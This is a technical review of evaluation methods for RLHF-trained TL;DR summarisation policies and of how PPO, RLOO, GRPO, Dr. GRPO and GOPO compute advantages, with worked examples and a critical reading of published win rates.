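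A judge model can agree with human raters on most individual pairs and still give a biased win rate. On DPO–PPO pairs, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with a human rater 67% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. Researchers often cite such figures as evidence that a judge is as good as a person. For the supervised policy, however, the same prompt gave 79% agreement but a win rate 11 points below the human one. The two win rates would have matched if the judge's disagreements with people had gone equally in both directions.

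A result on dialogue suggests that length can also change the ranking of training methods. Nguyen and colleagues used a reward model and an LLM judge to compare five methods on the HH dialogues. A version of DPO that discourages long answers ranked second by the reward model, with a win rate of 83.9%, but last by the judge, with 58.0%. Plain DPO's win rates were 81.8% by the reward model and 71.1% by the judge. The judge may have been biased towards longer answers, or the shorter answers may have left out something useful. The results table labels the judge GPT-4, but the appendix lists gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model, so it is unclear which was used.

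Newer LLMs still often disagree with human annotators about whether a summary is attributable to its source article. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) gave several LLMs the annotators' instructions and asked them to judge 7,793 summaries of news articles in several languages. The LLMs matched the human labels 70–74% of the time. A smaller model trained on the same kind of data did better, with a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels compared with 0.50 for the best LLM, but it had the advantage of learning the annotators' habits from examples.

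Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed 89% of the time, whereas human annotators agree only 73% of the time. Two judges that each matched the labels 72% of the time and made independent errors would agree on about 60% of summaries. So the two models mostly disagree with the labels on the same summaries. Some of those labels will be wrong, which would also lead both models to disagree with them. Still, a second LLM judge adds much less evidence than a second opinion normally would.

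### Human raters, and five verdicts on one comparison

Human raters are the standard for checking the other measures, but their judgements also depend on their instructions. Stiennon and colleagues told labellers to judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post, while Zhang, Ton and colleagues told theirs to prefer the more concise summary if it keeps all the essential points. Raters could therefore prefer a longer summary with one extra relevant fact under the first instruction, but choose the shorter one under the second.

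Asking several people about each pair reduces the noise. If each rater picks the majority's choice 83% of the time, as in the equal-difficulty case above, most of a group of three raters will pick it about 92% of the time. On pairs that truly divide opinion, extra raters help much less.

*GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same two TL;DR policies with a reward model, three LLM judges and human raters. One policy was trained with DPO and the other with GVPO, an optimiser described in a later section. Both started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and were trained on summaries scored by a public reward model.

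| Measure | DPO | GVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from the training reward model | 4.83 | 5.75 |
| "Win rate" | 68.3% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 69% |
| Human raters | 34% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 60% |

The "win rate" is the share of summaries that the reward model scored above the human-written summary, so it is another way of reporting validation reward. The paper doesn't define the judge and human columns, but the two entries in each column add up to 100, so they are almost certainly shares of direct comparisons between DPO and GVPO. The 13.5-point gap between GVPO's 79.5% win rate and its 66% from human raters doesn't show that the reward model overrated it, because the two figures compare GVPO with different opponents.

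A fairer comparison uses the average scores. GVPO's average is 0.92 higher, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of that size on every post would give it a win rate of about 72%. On this rough conversion, the reward model's result falls within the range of the other four.

All five measures favour GVPO, but the size of its lead varies. A paper that used only Gemini as a judge would report a lead of 20 points, and one that used only DeepSeek-R1 would report 50. The human evaluation is too small to show which margin is right. It used 100 samples and three workers, and if these gave 100 independent verdicts, the 95% interval is about 57% to 75%, which includes the results from all three LLM judges. Zhang, Hong and colleagues report no LLM or human comparison with the starting model. Only the reward model scored that model's summaries, giving them an average of 2.84 and a win rate of about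 42% against the human-written ones. The only evidence that either policy improved on the starting model therefore comes from the reward model used to train them.

### How precise a win rate is

For a win rate p on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors on either side. With p = 0.58 and n = 500,

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 500) = 0.022,

so the interval is 0.58 ± 0.043, or about 0.54 to 0.62.

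| Prompts | 95% interval for a win rate of 0.58 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

On 100 prompts, a result of 0.58 does not rule out a tie or a small loss. The formula is for independent verdicts, so n should be the number of prompts, not verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues sampled two summaries for each of 512 prompts in their gold-model test, which gives 1,024 verdicts. Two summaries of the same post tend to win or lose together, so the effective sample size is between 512 and 1,024.

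Comparing two win rates takes more data than estimating one. Suppose one policy beats the human-written summaries 58% of the time and another beats them 55% of the time, each on its own 500 prompts. The 95% margin on the difference is about 6 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance. Bringing the margin down to 3 points would take about 2,100 prompts per policy.

Using the same prompts for both policies narrows the margin of error, because posts that are easy or hard for both cancel out. If the verdicts on the two policies differ on a quarter of the 500 prompts, the margin falls to about 4.4 points, which is still too wide to confirm a 3-point gap.

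The interval also leaves out the judge's bias and the variation between training runs. It applies to one trained policy, and a second run with a different random seed might do better or worse. The spread across seeds does not replace the interval, however. Nguyen and colleagues report judge win rates on dialogue with standard deviations of about 1 point over three seeds, but they used only 256 prompts, for which sampling error alone gives a margin of about 5 or 6 points. If the policies from all three seeds were tested on the same prompts, that error would barely show in the spread.

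The winner's curse also applies when a team picks the best checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints all have the same true win rate, about 0.58, and a team tests each on a different set of 500 prompts. The highest of the ten results will be about 3.4 percentage points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts corrects for this.

### The choice of opponent

Whether a win rate can reveal over-optimisation depends on the opponent. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's total preference as the probability that a person prefers its answer to one from the reference policy, averaged over prompts and both policies' answers. The reference policy doesn't change during training, so a fall in total preference means that people like the policy's answers less than before, relative to the same opponent. Human-written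 summaries work equally well as a fixed opponent.

A rival policy that is also training does not. In this invented case, the Bradley-Terry model holds and both policies get worse between two checkpoints:

| Step | A against human-written | B against human-written | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A has lost its whole advantage over the human-written summaries, and its lead over B grows from 10 points to 30 only because B has lost more. Someone who looked only at the last column would miss this and might recommend training for longer. The GVPO++ judge and human columns have the same limitation as that column. They support the claim that GVPO's summaries were better than DPO's, but they would look much the same if both policies had passed their peak.

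One weakness of a fixed opponent is that it may become too easy to beat. An improvement that raises a policy's win rate from 50% to 55% adds only about 1.4 points when the win rate is already 92%, which is roughly the highest that Nguyen and colleagues measured on TL;DR with their gold model. Two strong policies can then look almost equal when a direct comparison would separate them.

Two policies' win rates against a common opponent aren't always a safe basis for inferring which would win a direct comparison. This inference relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that preferences are transitive, and Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences probably are not. One policy might do better against human-written summaries because it avoids serious mistakes, yet lose to another policy that makes more mistakes but usually includes more of the post. A comparison of two training algorithms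 therefore needs the direct win rate to establish which policy people prefer, along with each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent at several points in training.

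## How each optimiser turns scores into updates

After the reward model scores a batch of summaries, the training algorithm calculates an advantage for each one, a number that determines how strongly to raise or lower that summary's probability. PPO, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), its variant Dr. GRPO, and Group Ordinal Policy Optimisation (GOPO) share most of the update and differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage.

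### The shared update

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, and let A be the advantage of that summary. The basic policy-gradient step moves the policy's parameters by

learning rate × average of [A × ∇ log π(y | x)],

where the average runs over the sampled summaries. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the summary's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the summary more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

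Using the raw score as the advantage would make training very noisy. If every summary of a post scored between 4 and 6, each sampled summary would get a strong upward push, whether it was good or bad. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average score for that post. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average step unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which summary the policy sampled. This is because probabilities sum to one, so the directions ∇ log π(y | x), weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero. A baseline that follows the post's average score also removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined for each post.

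Writing summaries is slow, so training code often takes several steps on one batch. After the first step, the summaries come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

ρ = new policy's probability of a token / old policy's probability of it,

and it maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip forces ρ into the given range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token whose ratio has risen to 1.3. If A = 2, the two terms are 2.6 and 2.4. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there if ρ rises further, so this token no longer affects the gradient. If A = −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4, the minimum is −2.6, and the gradient still lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore stops a token from moving further once it has gone 20% in the intended direction, but it allows corrections. It has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1.

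The group-based methods use the same clipped expression. Choi and colleagues give an objective for both GRPO and GOPO that averages this expression over the tokens of each summary, then over the group, and subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term.

### Five formulas for the advantage

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to forecast the final reward from the post and the part of the summary written so far. Let Vₜ be the forecast just before token t, and rₜ the reward attached to that token. In the TL;DR experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, every token carried its own KL charge and the last token also received the reward model's score. The critic's error at token t is

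δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

with the forecast after the last token set to zero. The advantage adds up the errors from that token onwards, with less weight on later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a three-token summary scores 1.0, there is no KL penalty, and the critic's forecasts before the three tokens are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The errors are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are about 0.58, 0.09 and 0.30. The first token gets most of the credit because the forecast rose sharply after it. The accuracy of these advantages depends on the critic, which also takes up memory and training time.

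The other four methods have no critic. They sample a group of G summaries for the same post and compare their scores, r₁ to r_G. Every token in a summary gets the same advantage, so an invented detail in an otherwise good summary becomes more probable along with the rest.

RLOO subtracts the average score of the other summaries in the group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 scores) / (G − 1).

Leaving out the summary's own score keeps the baseline independent of it. Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, subtracts the average of the whole group, including the summary itself:

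Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G).

Dr. GRPO's advantage always equals (G − 1)/G times RLOO's, where G is the group size, so the two differ only by a constant factor when G is fixed. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by each answer's length. In GRPO, that division makes every token of a long bad answer count for less.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

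Papers compute the standard deviation differently. The proof by Choi and colleagues divides the sum of squared deviations by G, while the GRPO formula in *RankBuffer* (2026), a method for open-ended generation, divides it by G − 1.

GOPO sorts the summaries by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and spaces the advantages evenly from 2 down to −2:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4(rankᵢ − 1)/(G − 1).

Equivalently, summary i's advantage is 4w − 2, where w is the share of the other summaries in the group that it outscores. A summary that outscores half of them has an advantage of zero. The formula applies only when ranks are distinct, so ties require an extra rule, such as giving tied summaries the average of the advantages for the ranks they occupy.

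| Optimiser | What the advantage discards |
|---|---|
| PPO | The part of the score that the critic predicted |
| RLOO, Dr. GRPO | The average score for the post |
| GRPO | The average score for the post and the spread around it |
| GOPO | Everything except the order of the scores |

None of the four group methods records whether a group is good or bad as a whole, so the best of eight poor summaries gets a positive advantage and the worst of eight excellent ones gets a negative one. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) replaced GRPO's group average with a fixed baseline of 0.5 on mathematics problems, where an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. This lowered accuracy and made training less stable. A fixed baseline makes even less sense for a TL;DR reward model, whose zero point can differ from post to post.

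### One group of five summaries

Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference with five rewards: 0.1, −1.0, 3.0, −0.1 and 0.0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation, using G − 1, is 1.52. Sorted by reward, the advantages are:

| Reward | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.25 | 2.60 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.375 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 0.0 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.26 | 0 |
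| −0.1 | −0.625 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −1 |
| −1.0 | −1.75 | −1.40 | −0.92 | −2 |

Within this group, the RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO advantages are multiples of one another. The ratio of the GRPO advantages to the other two changes between groups with different reward spreads. If every reward were a tenth as large, the RLOO and Dr. GRPO advantages would also be a tenth as large, while the GRPO and GOPO advantages would stay the same.

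The reward of 3.0 lifts the group's mean above the other four rewards. GRPO therefore makes the second-best summary less probable, even though it outscored three others. GOPO instead gives it an advantage of 1. The top summary accounts for 73% of the sum of squared advantages under GRPO but only 40% under GOPO, so GOPO reduces the influence of one extreme score on the update.

That helps only modestly if the 3.0 is a reward model error. GOPO still gives the top summary the largest possible advantage, 2, which is more than GRPO's 1.71. Even a reward of 300 could not raise GRPO's advantage above 1.79 in a group of five. If the top summary really is far better than the others, GOPO loses that information.

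GOPO also separates near-ties. Rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 get advantages that are 0.13 apart under GRPO but 2 apart under GOPO. Under GOPO, the advantages for rewards of 3.0 and 0.1 are only 1 apart.

If each reward contained an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, two summaries whose true scores differ by 0.1 would appear in the wrong order 36% of the time. GOPO would turn each mistake into a full step of advantage. These errors would largely average out over many posts, but they would make training noisier.

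A consistent scoring error does not average out. If a reward model adds 0.05 to any summary ending in a question, the bonus hardly matters in a group whose scores range over several points, but it can decide the order in a group of near-equal summaries. GOPO would then push the policy towards ending summaries with a question as hard as towards a real improvement. This becomes more likely as training narrows the range of summaries that the policy writes for each post.

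GRPO has a related problem, because dividing by the standard deviation gives groups with tiny score differences as much influence as groups with large ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by treating each reward as true quality plus noise. Noise then makes up the same share of the variance in GRPO's advantages as in the scores. If the noise variance is 0.04, that share is 4% in a group where quality has a variance of 1, but 94% in a group where it has a variance of 0.0025. GRPO weights the two groups equally, whereas under Dr. GRPO, which skips this division, the advantages in the second group would be about a fifth the size of those in the first.

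In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores made the answers more varied and raised win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests of general instruction following. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. GOPO should be at least as sensitive to reward noise as GRPO, because it assigns the same set of advantages to every group, however close the scores are.

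### The case for ranks

Choi and colleagues trust the order of the scores more than the distances between them because a reward model learns from comparisons. Using ranks removes any error that leaves the reported score an increasing function of the correct one, since the order is unchanged. For example, cubing the five rewards gives 0.001, −1, 27, −0.001 and 0, and the GOPO advantages stay the same. But the GRPO value for the second-best summary moves from −0.20 to −0.43, almost the same as the values for the third and fourth, and the value for the worst shrinks from −0.92 to −0.51.

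Although the reward model is trained on comparisons, the size of the gap between two rewards still carries information. The Bradley-Terry loss fits these gaps, so a gap of 0.1 predicts that 52% of people will choose the higher-scoring summary and a gap of 2.9 predicts 95%. GOPO treats both predictions as certain wins. If we replace "outscores" in the share w with the Bradley-Terry probability of winning and calculate 4w − 2 as before, the five rewards in the table give, from highest to lowest, 1.84, −0.12, −0.22, −0.32 and −1.17. These values are much closer to GRPO's than to GOPO's, so GOPO's even spacing is an improvement only if the reward model's predicted probabilities are badly wrong.

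Niu and colleagues argue that reward model scores tend to grow without limit. For a labelled pair with score gap δ between the chosen and the rejected answer, the slope of the loss is σ(δ) − 1. This is negative for every finite gap, so training always favours a wider one. The argument holds for a pair that every labeller would decide the same way. If a share q of labellers prefer the first answer, the average slope is σ(δ) − q, which reaches zero at δ = ln(q/(1 − q)). With q = 0.83, the best gap is about 1.6. TL;DR labellers often disagree, so their labels limit the gaps unless the reward model memorises individual labels.

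*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the narrower point that a score gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference in quality for some outputs and mean nothing for others. Ranks don't solve this problem, because if the gap is meaningless, so is the order of the two summaries, and GOPO still places them at least one rank apart.

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, tested how consistently a language model orders answers when it rates them from 1 to 10. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated eight answers and had the model score each one 16 times. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 scorings put the answers in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.614, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of scorings. They consider 0.9 the minimum for stable training.

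So an LLM rater's ordering can be quite unreliable, particularly when the answers are similar. The test does not carry over directly to a TL;DR reward model, which always gives the same summary the same score but can still be wrong. If it ranks a worse summary above a better one, GOPO keeps the mistake and discards the small score gap, the only evidence that might have suggested caution.

### The size of GOPO's advantages

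GOPO changes the size of the advantages as well as their spacing. When the standard deviation uses G, GRPO's squared advantages average exactly 1 in every group. GOPO's average

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)),

which is 2 in the five-summary example and 1.71 for the groups of eight that Choi and colleagues use in training.

Their Theorem 3.1 connects this number to the gradient. Write the gradient as g = (1/G) × the sum of AᵢXᵢ, where Xᵢ is the direction that summary i contributes, and leave out clipping and the KL penalty. Now fix the post and the advantages. The gradient splits into its expected value and a random remainder, ξ. If the remainders from different summaries are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², then

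expected ‖ξ‖² = (σ²/G) × average squared advantage.

Dividing the GOPO result by the GRPO result leaves the ratio of their average squared advantages:

| Group size G | Squared-norm ratio, GOPO to GRPO | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.22 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| Very large | 1.33 | 1.15 |

If the GRPO code divides by G − 1 when calculating the standard deviation, its advantages are slightly smaller and the ratio at G = 8 rises to 1.96.

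The theorem titled "Larger Gradient Norms" concerns only the random remainder, and a larger remainder is no benefit in itself. Multiplying every GRPO advantage by 1.31 would increase the noise by the same amount, along with a proportional increase in the useful part of the gradient, so the theorem doesn't show that ranks give a clearer signal. The ratio of 1.31 depends on the end points of ±2, which Choi and colleagues picked to match two standard deviations. With end points of ±1.53 and a group of eight, GOPO would have the same average squared advantage as GRPO.

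Larger advantages weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 with β fixed has the same effect on this balance as dividing β by 1.31, so GOPO at β = 0.05 has roughly the balance of GRPO at β = 0.038. Many teams train with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This largely cancels an increase that affects the whole gradient, but it can't restore the balance between reward and penalty.

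Choi and colleagues also attribute the steep rise in KL under GOPO to the length of the gradient. For a small step in the direction g, the KL divergence between the new and old policies grows roughly with the square of that length. Comparing GOPO with GRPO at the same β and number of steps therefore tests two changes at once, the even spacing and the weaker penalty. Scaling GOPO's advantages to a mean square of 1 would separate them.

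The same paper also considers large groups. Suppose no Xᵢ is longer than some constant C. GOPO's advantages never exceed 2, so the reward part of its gradient cannot be longer than 2C. For GRPO, Choi and colleagues assume that the standardised rewards have no heavy tails. The largest of G such values then grows roughly with √(log G), and so does the bound on the reward part of GRPO's gradient. They conclude that GOPO is robust for large groups, while GRPO's gradient tends to grow with group size.

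The gradient need not grow just because its upper bound does, and a tighter bound is available here. GRPO's squared advantages average 1, so their absolute values average at most 1, and the gradient's length is at most C at any group size. The same reasoning lowers GOPO's bound from 2C to 1.14C for groups of eight, and towards C for larger groups. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer GOPO when groups are large.

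### Other algorithms that use order

The method of Patel and colleagues, ODRPO, is for raters that give whole-number scores. It turns a score from 1 to 10 into ten yes-or-no results, one for each threshold k that the answer may or may not reach. With μₖ as the share of the group that reaches threshold k, and σₖ as the standard deviation of the results there, the advantage is

Aᵢ = sum over k of wₖ × ([1 if rᵢ ≥ k, otherwise 0] − μₖ) / σₖ.

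The size of a score gap still matters, despite the word "ordinal" in the method's full name, because a gap of four points crosses four thresholds. Much of the limit on outliers comes from the weights wₖ. Dividing by σₖ multiplies differences by 2.0 at a threshold that half the group reaches, but by 3.0 at one that a single answer in eight reaches, so the division alone favours an isolated high score. One of the paper's weighting schemes multiplies these figures by 1.10 and 0.54, giving 2.2 and 1.6, so the threshold that half the group reaches now counts more. The scheme also multiplies by √k, which restores some weight to the higher thresholds.

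Patel and colleagues report gains over MaxRL of up to 14.8% on a test of factual grounding and 7.5% on AlpacaEval. MaxRL is an algorithm that divides by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation. Compared with GRPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model, the better version of ODRPO raised the factual score from 19.0% to 20.0% and the AlpacaEval win rate from 56.9% to 58.1%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.4 points from sampling alone, and the 1.2-point gain could be chance.

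Evenly spaced ranks did worse than z-scores in one direct test. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a joke-writing model on a fixed set of 24 candidate jokes per prompt, which an LLM judge had rated in pairwise contests. They turned the ratings into advantages, converted those into positive weights with an exponential formula, and fine-tuned the model to imitate every candidate in proportion to its weight. On 50 news headlines, the model earned a rating of 1093 when the advantages were z-scores, as in GRPO, and 955 when they were ranks evenly spaced from 1 to −1. That gap implies that the z-score version would win about 69% of direct contests.

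Ajayi and Mitra conclude that even spacing discards useful information about how much better the best jokes are. That may be right, but the ranks also had a standard deviation of 0.60 instead of 1, which flattened the weights. The lower-ranked half of the jokes still carried 26% of the total weight under their formula, so much of the training went into imitating those jokes. The ranks changed both the spacing and the size of the advantages, as they do in GOPO, though here they made the advantages smaller. The training was also quite different from reinforcement learning, since the model never wrote new jokes for the judge to score and no joke had a negative weight.

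Other methods avoid this confusion by normalising the ranks. *RankBuffer* ranks each new answer using stored answers to the same prompt, then assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. It adds a reward for following the required format and applies the usual GRPO formula. In the RLRR framework, Niu and colleagues' method for tasks without a checkable answer spaces the rewards from 1 to 0 instead. The standard GRPO formula removes this difference in scale. In a group of eight, ranks alone give advantages from about 1.43 to −1.43, evenly spaced like GOPO's but without their extra size.

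Niu and colleagues tested RLRR on WritingBench, where a specialised model grades writing in several genres. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either a reward model's raw scores or ranks derived from them. With Skywork, a public reward model from the same family as the one Choi and colleagues use for TL;DR, ranks raised the result from 72.88 to 73.64. With another reward model, URM, they raised it from 73.12 to 74.71. This is the closest evidence in this report on how evenly spaced ranks perform when advantages are of ordinary size, and it suggests a small benefit.

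Their results on mathematics are harder to attribute to ranking. RLRR's average accuracy was 1.0 point higher than GRPO's with groups of eight, but the two tied at 55.4% with groups of 16. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, whereas ranking creates differences within it. In another test, over four benchmarks, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above wrong ones and otherwise ordered them at random. Average accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 36.3% for GRPO and 38.0% when a trained model supplied the order. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on judging which of two correct answers was better. Scores from a TL;DR reward model rarely tie, so the benefit of breaking ties would mostly disappear on summaries.

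Changing how the order was produced had a much larger effect on writing. Niu and colleagues trained a reward model to read several answers together and rank them, instead of scoring each one alone. The policy trained on its rankings reached 81.33 on WritingBench, 6.6 points above the best result from converted scores. The team also built preference data specifically to train this reward model, so part of the gain may come from better-matched data.

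## Rank-based against group-relative training on TL;DR

In their GOPO paper, posted on 1 February 2026, Choi and colleagues report that GOPO earns more reward than GRPO throughout training, that an LLM judge prefers its output at most checkpoints, and that it reaches comparable quality in about half the steps. No other team seems to have repeated the TL;DR experiment.

### Models and settings

The policies are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The paper mentions no fine-tuning on human-written TL;DR summaries, so the starting models appear to be general assistants with no special training in how short a Reddit TL;DR usually is.

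| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Posts per step | 128 |
| Summaries per post | 8 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, after 10 warm-up steps |
| Longest output allowed | 2,048 tokens |
| Training steps | 500 (1.7B), 250 (4B), 200 (8B) |
| KL weight β | Not stated |
| Rollout temperature | Not stated |
| Number of posts judged | Not stated |

The larger models trained for fewer steps because the team stopped them at roughly the KL divergence that the smallest GOPO policy had reached by step 500.

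The three missing values make the results harder to interpret. GOPO's larger advantages weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, and how much that matters depends on β. The rollout temperature affects how much the eight summaries of a post differ, and so how often GOPO ranks nearly equal summaries. Without the number of judged posts, readers cannot calculate the sampling error of a win rate. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these values in the released code.

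Choi and colleagues scored the summaries with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, also built on Qwen3. They chose it for its high rank on RewardBench, a general test of reward models that covers question answering, instruction following and fact checking. They don't report how often it agrees with the human labels on TL;DR pairs.

Both algorithms depend on that agreement. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, points out that putting two answers in the wrong order can push GRPO's policy in the wrong direction. GOPO also assumes that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than the gaps between them. The public TL;DR preference pairs would allow a direct test of this assumption. If Skywork scored the labellers' preferred summary higher about as often as labellers agree with each other, the order would be sound. If summaries with a predicted win rate of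 73% won 73% of the time, the gaps would be sound too, and there would be little reason to discard them.

### Higher reward, from the same reward model

GOPO's training and validation rewards stayed above GRPO's throughout training at all three sizes. The table shows when GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward, and the judge's win rate for that early GOPO checkpoint against the final GRPO policy.

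| Policy | Total steps | GRPO's final validation reward | GOPO matched it at step | Early GOPO's win rate against final GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 200 | 21.44 | 100 | 0.52 |
| 4B | 250 | 0.59 | 125 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B | 500 | 15.64 | 250 | 0.52 |

The 0.59 for the 4B policy is odd, because the paper plots training reward for the same run on an axis from 12 to 20 and defines validation reward in the same way. The validation curve must therefore use a different scale, which the paper doesn't explain, so the 4B result deserves less weight until the scale is clear.

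The validation curves add little to the training curves. At 128 posts a step, the 8B run used 25,600 posts and the 1.7B run used 64,000, while the standard training split has about 117,000. Unless the code drew some posts more than once, the training reward also measured performance on posts the policy had not seen before.

Both curves also come from Skywork, so they can't show over-optimisation, and Choi and colleagues had no gold reward model to check for it.

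### Twice as fast, and drifting twice as fast

A step takes about the same computing time under either algorithm, since both sample and score 1,024 summaries. By matching GRPO at step 100 instead of step 200, GOPO therefore saves about 102,000 summaries and roughly half the computing time. Choi and colleagues call GOPO twice as fast on this basis, and the win rates of 0.50 to 0.52 support their view that the early GOPO policies are about as good as the final GRPO ones.

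But GOPO also moves away from the starting model about twice as fast. It reached GRPO's final KL divergence at step 100 for the 8B policy, step 125 for 4B and step 275 for 1.7B. The first two are the same steps at which it matched GRPO's reward, and the third is only 25 steps later. GOPO therefore seems to get about the same reward for a given amount of drift, and to get there sooner. (GRPO's final KL values were 0.40, 0.51 and 0.46. The paper doesn't say whether they are totals for a summary or averages per token, so they can't be compared with the 14 and 18 nats of the 2020 policies.)

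A higher learning rate might speed up GRPO in the same way. Choi and colleagues give one learning rate for both algorithms and report no attempt to tune it for GRPO. They also did not try multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 to match the size of GOPO's in a group of eight.

That factor probably doesn't explain the whole gain. If progress were proportional to the size of the advantages, GOPO would need about 153 steps to match 200 steps of GRPO, but it needed only 100. The even spacing or the relatively weaker KL penalty may account for the rest.

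Another useful control would keep the ranks but change the spacing between them. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which covers training one model to imitate another's outputs, includes a baseline that replaces each score with the matching quantile of a normal distribution. This puts the middle-ranked answers close together and spaces out those near the top and bottom. If that version did as well as GOPO on TL;DR, even spacing would not be essential. The distillation paper favours a method that keeps more of the score gaps, because replacing scores with ranks weakens the information in the scores.

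### What the judge preferred

Choi and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge. For each post, it saw one summary from each policy in random order and picked a winner on five criteria:

- **Helpfulness:** whether the response meets the core needs of the prompt.
- **Correctness:** whether it is accurate and relevant, without invented information.
- **Coherence:** whether it is clear, logical and consistent.
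- **Complexity:** its intellectual depth and sophistication, including vocabulary and sentence structure.
- **Verbosity:** whether it is too brief, too long or about right.

The summary that won at least three criteria won the comparison.

This rubric is better suited to judging a general assistant's answers than Reddit summaries. A summary that invents a fact may lose only on correctness and still win on the other four criteria, whereas the 2020 labellers had to put faithfulness to the post first. The complexity criterion could favour the worse summary, since a good TL;DR of a post about a first date needs no sophisticated vocabulary.

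The win rates below compare policies after the same number of steps, at a decoding temperature of 0.5. The averages are calculated from the paper's tables.

| Policy | Checkpoints | Lowest | Average | Highest | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 4B | 10 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

GOPO wins more often than it loses at 26 of the 28 checkpoints. The exceptions are the 4B policies at steps 200 and 225, where its win rates are 0.49 and 0.46.

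Those two results contradict the paper's statement that, whenever training stops, the GOPO policy is "guaranteed to either tie or win" against GRPO's. The abstract claims only an improvement at most intermediate steps, which fits the tables. The main text illustrates the guarantee with the 8B and 1.7B TL;DR runs and a 4B run on chat, and puts the weaker 4B TL;DR run in an appendix. Even the 4B chat run starts with a GOPO win rate of 0.47.

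Choi and colleagues describe the wins as statistically significant, with confidence intervals based on several generation seeds. The seeds were used to sample new summaries from the same two trained policies, and they report no repeated training runs, so the intervals leave out the variation between runs.

The scatter between checkpoints gives a rough idea of the noise. The 1.7B win rate goes from 0.54 at step 150 to 0.62 at step 200 and back to 0.54 at step 250, and GOPO's real advantage is unlikely to have risen and fallen that quickly. The standard deviation across the ten checkpoints is about 0.035. If all of that were sampling error, it would imply about 200 judged posts per checkpoint.

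The averages are more convincing than any single checkpoint. With that much noise, an average over ten checkpoints would have a standard error of about 0.011, so the 1.7B average of 0.55 is clearly above a tie. This assumes that the judge saw different posts each time. If the team reused posts, some error would be common to all ten results and would not show up in the scatter between them.

### Better than GRPO, but is either better than before?

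In all of these comparisons, GPT-5 judged one trained policy's summaries against the other's, never against human-written summaries or the starting model's. GOPO could therefore win 57% of the time even if both algorithms had made the summaries worse.

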